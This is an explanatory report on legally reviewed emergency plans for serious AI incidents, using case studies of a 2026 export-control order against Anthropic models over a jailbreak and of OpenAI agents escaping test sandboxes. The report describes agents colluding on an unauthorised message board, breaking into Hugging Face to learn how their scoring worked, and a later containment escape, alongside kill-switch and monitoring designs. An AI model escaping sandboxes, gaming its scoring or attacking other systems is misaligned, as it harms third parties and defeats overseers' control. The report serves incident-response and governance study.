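# Pre-authorised emergency plans for serious AI incidents and their legal review

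## What it means to approve an emergency plan in advance

A pre-authorised emergency plan is one that a government or a company writes and approves before an emergency. It takes effect only if a stated condition comes true or an official activates it. Governments have long kept such plans for wars and epidemics. Some now want them for artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to write formal plans for particular AI dangers, each with a trigger, the facts that someone must establish before the plan may take effect. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

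Emergency plans approved in advance are hard to control by law, because most legal controls on government apply to its actions. A person who receives an order can challenge it in court, but an unused plan has not yet harmed anyone. It may therefore get no outside scrutiny until the day it is used, when there is least time for it.

### From draft to expiry

In an invented example, a statute already lets a minister suspend an AI service that threatens life, and the ministry prepares an order to suspend one company's frontier model for seven days. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The order would make the company stop inference, which is the running of the finished model to produce answers. The model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine what it produces, would stay on the company's disks. These definitions follow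 the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | What is legally true |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Staff write the order and leave blanks for the date and the evidence. | The text binds nobody. The company may run the model as before. |
| Legally reviewed | The ministry's lawyers compare the text with the statute and with other legal limits. | Their opinion is advice. It cannot make an unlawful order lawful, and a court may later disagree with it. |
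| Approved | The minister accepts the text as the ministry's response. | Officials may have new instructions inside the ministry. The company still has no duty to stop. |
| Held | The text waits, perhaps for years. | Nothing changes for the company. If parliament repeals the statute, the text loses its basis although nobody has altered a word. |
| Activated | The minister finds that the model threatens life, signs the order and sends it. | The company must stop inference. It can also go to court, where the judges will look at the statute and at the facts of that day. |
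| Ended | The seven days run out, the minister withdraws the order, or a court strikes it down. | The company may restart the model. Lawsuits over losses or disobedience can continue. |

The seven-day limit is an expiry clause, a provision that ends an order or a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Lawmakers have given little thought to how an AI stoppage should end. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

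The ministry's own lawyers carry out the legal review in the table. Oversight is scrutiny by people outside the body that wrote the plan, such as legislators, judges or inspectors. A plan can pass through the first four stages without any oversight.

### A plan, a power and an order

A power is a legal permission to do something to other people. An order is one use of a power, addressed to somebody who must obey. A plan creates neither. Without the statute in the example, staff could still draft the order and a minister could still approve it over the lawyers' objections, but the company could legally ignore it when the emergency came.

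Perez makes a similar point about the "kill switch", a means of turning an AI system off. Before anyone may use one against another party's system, the law has to settle who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. As of October 2026 Perez found no AI-specific law in the United States that gave anyone the power to halt a running system. California and New York require reports of a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. But neither state's law specifies what the office that receives the report should do next, or ensures that it has the authority to step in. Officials who want to act must find that authority in an older, general law.

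Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle in cases such as deepfakes and fraud was mostly that somebody had the practical means to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use them. In cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means. This split is rough because it rests on the models' judgements about what might have happened, but it suggests that a valid order can fail for lack of a way to carry it out. For instance, if a company stops its model from answering, an agent program running on another firm's server may keep following instructions it has already received.

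A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without the public powers a government would need, so an approved internal plan gives it most of the authority it needs, subject to its contracts and the general law. That authority does not extend to a copy of the weights that somebody else is running.

### Four forms of advance approval

The order in the example is a ready-to-sign order, a finished legal text that has no legal force until an authorised official signs it. Preparing it in advance saves hours of drafting during the emergency and gives lawyers time to get the wording right. However, the text may suit the emergency its drafters imagined better than the one that occurs, and its existence can stay secret for decades, as with the draft emergency orders held for American presidents.

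In advance delegation, a superior gives a subordinate permission to act later if stated conditions arise. This makes a response possible even if the superior is dead or cannot be reached, but it leaves a more junior person to decide, perhaps alone, whether the conditions have been met.

A third method is to pass a dormant statute, which is in force from the start but grants powers that apply only after a formal finding, such as a declared emergency. Perez discusses Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization as an example. Under the Act, the head of any central government agency may request the emergency shutdown of an information service when harm to life or body is imminent, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's AI law contains a transitional power that depends on the state authority's own determination of serious harm. The advantage of a dormant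 statute is that a legislature has debated it and the public can read it. The drawback is that the legislature decides years before the facts are known, and usually leaves the decisive finding to the executive.

Lastly, a government can draft a complete bill in advance, which ministers introduce only when the crisis comes. Legislators keep the final say and can judge the bill against the actual danger, but they have to be able to meet, and they may have only a day or two to read a very long text.

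The forms take legal effect at different times. A ready-to-sign order has no legal effect until it is signed, and a bill has none until it becomes law. A delegation changes who may act within government on the day the superior grants it, because the subordinate's later act will count as authorised, provided the superior had the power to delegate. The forms can also be combined. A ready-to-sign order will often rely on a dormant statute, and is then only as legally sound as that statute.

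### Misuse and loss of control

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, large-scale harm. The two main kinds are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use AI for an attack, for example to break into computer networks or to develop a biological weapon. Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. RAND, an American research organisation, published their report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in July 2025.

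The same technical measure may work against both misuse and loss of control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the example of shutting down a data centre, whether a rogue AI is running there or an attacker is using an AI there for a large cyberattack. The legal basis for acting is less similar. In a misuse case, the police can pursue the culprit under ordinary criminal law, and a company can close the culprit's account. After a loss of control there may be no culprit, and the order has to be addressed to a developer or a data centre that may have broken no rule.

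*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the London policy institute Chatham House, uses a wider classification that adds systemic risks, such as the main AI providers failing simultaneously and causing banks and hospitals to fail too. This risk matters when drafting a shutdown order, because suddenly switching off a widely used model could cause much the same collapse.

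An emergency plan needs a trigger that an official can apply under pressure, and "loss of control" is not yet defined clearly enough to serve as one. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they disagree even on whether control must be impossible to regain. They propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They warn that without such distinctions, people may raise the alarm over events that fall well short of loss of control.

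*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates loss-of-control scenarios by how hard it is to recover. Scenarios in which control is extremely costly to regain need a response plan. When control is impossible to regain, a response plan is no use, and the only remedy is to make infrastructure more secure beforehand so that fewer scenarios become unrecoverable. The paper then divides the extremely costly cases by cause, which is directly relevant to advance approval.

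An accidental loss of control comes from systems that interact too fast, or depend on one another too closely, for people to supervise. It calls for circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange in a crash. No official makes a decision when a circuit-breaker trips, so it can only be approved in advance. An adversarial loss of control involves an AI system that works against its overseers. For this, Gruetzemacher wants a series of deliberate steps, each needing permission from a higher level than the last: isolating particular systems, then disrupting networks and data centres, and finally cutting electric power, which would cause catastrophic harm to the population. The danger should be roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. That is a sensible test of proportion, but an official could not apply it without detection and verification, which Gruetzemacher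 leaves outside the framework.

### Why prepare early, and why hesitate

The argument for preparing early is mostly that it saves time. Chatham House argues that governments should not have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. It proposes "off-the-shelf" agreements, which are treaties and protocols that states draft in calm conditions and bring out when a disaster creates the political will. States would first settle an agreement's scope and main obligations, then build the rest in modules to suit different crises, and they would rely on existing enforcement bodies. They could support a draft without yet signing it, and sign it without yet carrying it out, which leaves the hardest disputes for later. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (a group of gases used in cooling). An American-led draft had been ready years before enough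 governments agreed. This precedent supports only part of the argument, because governments could schedule the Kigali negotiations, nobody had to act within hours, and the draft gave no official power over a company.

RAND ran four exercises in 2025 in which players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. They faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learned, a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted a detailed plan, made before the crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and believed that the United States had not done the thinking needed for one. The exercises are better evidence of what people in those roles find missing than of how likely a loss of control is, because the organisers chose that scenario. Only 17 of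 the 50 players were current or former officials.

The main worry is that officials will use prepared powers too readily. Once an order is written and lawyers have approved it, an official can act on it as easily in a doubtful case as in a real one. Gruetzemacher welcomes a related effect, that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic containment if society has prepared for the harm it will do. This readiness helps when the danger is real but leads to needless harm in a false alarm. According to Smith and colleagues, the RAND players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. Officials with a ready-made order would be deciding whether to use it in that same frame of mind.

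Without a plan, however, officials will improvise, and their orders may well be broader than planned ones. The RAND players did not know which machines were most at risk or whether they could shut down only those. A plan can answer such questions beforehand and narrow what the government does. Much then depends on whether limits are prepared along with the powers. Chatham House recommends contingency powers that start automatically under pre-defined conditions, with scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency. Somebody still has to judge whether the conditions are met. Automatic activation makes it harder for a minister to invent an emergency, but it also makes it harder to hold back when the conditions are formally met and there is no danger.

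Three AI cases from 2026, and five older ones that range from Cold War nuclear permissions to a British pandemic bill, bear on three questions:

1. Can a government or a company lawfully approve a response before the facts exist, and where does the power to carry it out come from?
2. Who, apart from the people who wrote the plan, could check it against the law while it is still waiting, and would they get to see it?
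3. What became of earlier plans that officials kept secret or never used, and did anyone keep them within the law as the years passed?

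## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it could no longer let foreigners use its two newest models without a licence. Within hours Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. As Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

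Officials had no AI-specific power to stop a model, so they relied on export control law, which is normally used to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. They also had no public procedure for such an emergency, although the White House had issued an order on the security of frontier models ten days earlier.

### The shelved order and its successor

President Trump had planned to sign a first version of that order on 21 May. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would hurt American companies in competition with China, CyberScoop reported in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

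Under the seven-page draft, developers could voluntarily show the government a new model up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and cybersecurity, would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covered. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes. Some of the reported objections concerned the 90-day period, according to PPC Land (2026), which dates the postponement a day late.

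Trump signed the successor, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The text is nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), but it shortens the 90-day period to 30 days.

Neither version provided a way to stop a model in an emergency or specified who could order a withdrawal, on what evidence or for how long. The clearinghouse would help repair software in which an AI system had found weaknesses, and another section directed prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking. The voluntary scheme did not yet exist when the emergency came, because agencies had until the start of August to design it.

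Both versions also said that the scheme should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing of new models. This clause did not protect Anthropic because it limits only the section on voluntary access, and the signed order elsewhere preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without breaching the president's order. Critics said that this amounted to the licensing he had ruled out, as Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

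### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

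*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials had thus chosen export controls as their legal tool in advance. Nobody has made public a draft of the letter from that period, or a legal opinion on it.

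On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. According to an Anthropic source, officials called the company at 1 pm the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

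The letter covered only "foreign persons", broadly people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, wherever they were. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it had kept the service open, it would have risked criminal and civil penalties whenever a foreign person logged in. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the fault.

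On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can write a public rule that binds everybody or send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter binds immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a rule. According to Just Security's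 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a broader public rule.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India.

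Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in listed countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter, however, covered every country. Commerce could argue that a hostile intelligence service can easily reach an online model through a third country, and the section covers diversion as well as direct use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

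The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text, as reproduced by LegalFix, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which plainly fits a letter to one company. But those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up an interagency process with a period for public comment. Commerce has not shown that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through that process. Its best reply would be that a control is hardly "interim" if the full process has to finish first, but the reference to subsection (a) makes that reading difficult.

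Four members of Congress from both parties raised this problem with Lutnick on 18 June in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two of the letter's references are wrong. Its body cites the export regulations as title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers aviation, although its first question gives the correct title, 15. The letter also cites subsection (b) of section 4817 for the notice process, which is in subsection (a).

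### Whether remote use is an export

When someone uses Fable 5, a prompt travels to Anthropic's computers and an answer comes back, while the model's weights stay on those computers. Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which distinguished three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the dangerous answers, and access to the running model.

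The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A control on the weights would cover Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, but it would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

A model's answers are harder to classify. The Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build such software might therefore count as an export when it reached a foreigner. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, as the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The letter did not specify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

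The government's case is weakest on access itself. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of that technology.

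According to the Harvard essay, Commerce would most likely answer by citing "distillation", in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so the risk is real. The essay responds that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's replies one. Commerce could still say that opinions written for the cloud software of 2009 did not anticipate a service that writes attack code on request. That would be a good reason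 to change the rule, but BIS had not changed it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law. BIS's own published opinions are better evidence of whether it has the power.

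Other statutes might not have given the government a stronger legal basis. The Harvard essay notes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On the arguments above, the government had its strongest legal case for keeping foreign staff away from the weights. Its case for keeping the public away from Fable 5, which was the reason for sending the letter, was doubtful.

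### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separated the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the control "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself compared Mythos to a weapon, so it could hardly treat a bypass that let people use it as minor.

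The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient, according to Digital Today. Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

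Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received no written evidence and no details of the security concern. It understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could make a model wholly resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore argued that withdrawing a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

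By 30 June Anthropic had tested that comparison, and several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. Every other model Anthropic tried could also write such code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

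These tests undercut the claim that the technique gave attackers something new. But they come from the company with the most to lose, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have unlocked. Katie Moussouris, an outside security executive who had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The government has not published evidence that would let anyone check its more serious view.

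The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, while Anthropic's source said the 1 pm call came without earlier notice of a security threat. The letter came more than four hours after that call, so Anthropic had some time to argue its case after the 90-minute deadline, but it seems to have done so without a written statement of what it had to answer.

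### Review inside government, and questions from Congress

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

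Bessent took part in the calls with Amodei and the NSA looked at Amazon's findings, so his testimony does not mean that Commerce acted alone. But no other department had a formal opportunity to object to the letter's legal basis or breadth. The reference to the Center is also awkward for the government, because Anthropic says that the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick ordered it off the market, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

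Committee members from both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June order. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government first. The improvised response of 12 June has become a standing threat to developers who do not follow a nominally voluntary scheme, and there is still no written rule on when Commerce would carry it out.

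### What a prepared plan would have had to settle

A plan would first have needed a standard of evidence. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore have no agreed point at which to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
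- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Under the first criterion, officials would have had to run Amazon's examples on rival models before acting against Fable 5. A government could adopt such a scale as a trigger, but it should not let the companies bound by the trigger set the thresholds. The scale would also not help with stolen weights or a loss of control.

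On scope, officials would have needed to find out beforehand which partial restrictions a developer can carry out. The order restricted access by nationality, but in practice it cut off everyone. Cutting off only Fable 5, or only its programming functions, might have met the concern about the jailbreak with less disruption. The government had already approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to an earlier Mythos model. On 12 June it could have used that list to exempt the people defending important networks, who instead waited two weeks for a partial exemption.

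The right amount of notice depends on the danger. If attackers are using a model against a power grid, even 90 minutes may be too long. If researchers have found a technique and nobody is known to have done harm with it, a company can reasonably expect a written summary of the evidence and a day or so to answer. A plan could set different periods for the two cases. It could also provide for customers, who had no warning. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the switch-off.

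In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but a licence application provides no independent check on whether the order is lawful. The first known court challenge came from a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, so a plan would need a judge or another independent reviewer who could act within days. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal shutdown power.

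The conditions for lifting the licence requirement were equally open. It applied "until further notice", with no expiry clause. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, and who would decide. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued older cooperation, and nobody has shown that Lutnick demanded it as a condition of release. But a company whose main product is offline has good reason to agree to things that have little to do with the original fault. Officials would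 have had less room to bargain if the plan had set the test for lifting beforehand, such as government testers confirming that the reported technique no longer works.

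## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and existing response plans for AI

In June the US government stopped a model without having a plan for doing so. In July OpenAI had a plan and full control of its own computers, but took eleven days to notice that its AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools, had reached the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and Hugging Face removed them before OpenAI knew they were there.

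### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. On 8 July agents got past the restrictions and reached the internet, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the system that runs Hugging Face's live service and took credentials, some private data and copies of internal code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a more restricted form, also took part.

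OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, though nobody had told them to. Many had a test task that was impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They often recognised that this was outside their task but went ahead to help the other agents, although a few refused.

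METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave it more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigation covered only seven questions that the two had agreed on. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so all information about who noticed the agents inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

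### Who noticed, and who stopped it

OpenAI missed at least three chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found agents on the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later problems did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call team advised staff that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed that service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the hacking tests restart on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

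Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut the agents off on 13 July. It told the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Governments that plan to shut down widely used models in an emergency should consider that the people investigating it may be relying on one of them.

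After losing access to Hugging Face, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day it linked the runs to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI reported that the research models' work was shut down by 23 July. It stopped training the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down one more version that it had overlooked.

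OpenAI could lawfully have stopped these runs at any time. It was slow to do so because staff who saw parts of the problem did not recognise it as an emergency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signs should have led to a quicker response, and says the monitoring now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this comparison already knowing what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

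### OpenAI's promise to halt, and its first pause

Long before July, OpenAI had published a rule for stopping its own work. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, the highest of which is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported four days after the company disclosed the incident. Some safety experts thought the July agents might already have reached the Critical threshold.

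OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

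This fell short of a halt to further development. OpenAI could reply that it had found only that Astra *might* be Critical, and that the framework lets work continue once the company has specified its safeguards. The wording allows that reading, but it also makes the trigger weakest when the evidence is uncertain, which is when a company under commercial pressure most needs a firm rule.

OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. After the break-in, it promised to add triggers graded by severity and to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If a plan is vague on those points, it gives the on-call team little help when an alert arrives.

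One of the new rules corrects this. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the agents' activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it if the monitors gave the alert the highest severity rating.

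### The second pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

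Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. An outsider could check this safeguard but not the company's confidence, and a restart rule based on that confidence would permit almost any date.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the mechanism:

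1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training experiment, and the job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model. That software checks whether Control Room still permits the job.
3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room a request with the same number.
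4. Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses all its later requests.

The software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, so a terminated job may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. This arrangement is a circuit-breaker because the monitor can order a halt without waiting for a person. The Insider adds that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system.

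The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. If people have to decide, the two half-hour periods come first, so the whole response could take about an hour even if everyone meets the targets. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters. But Control Room would not have removed the software the agents left running on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has the authority to stop its own model, but it needs another company's consent to enter that company's machines and remove what the model left there. A response plan should list whom to call for that consent.

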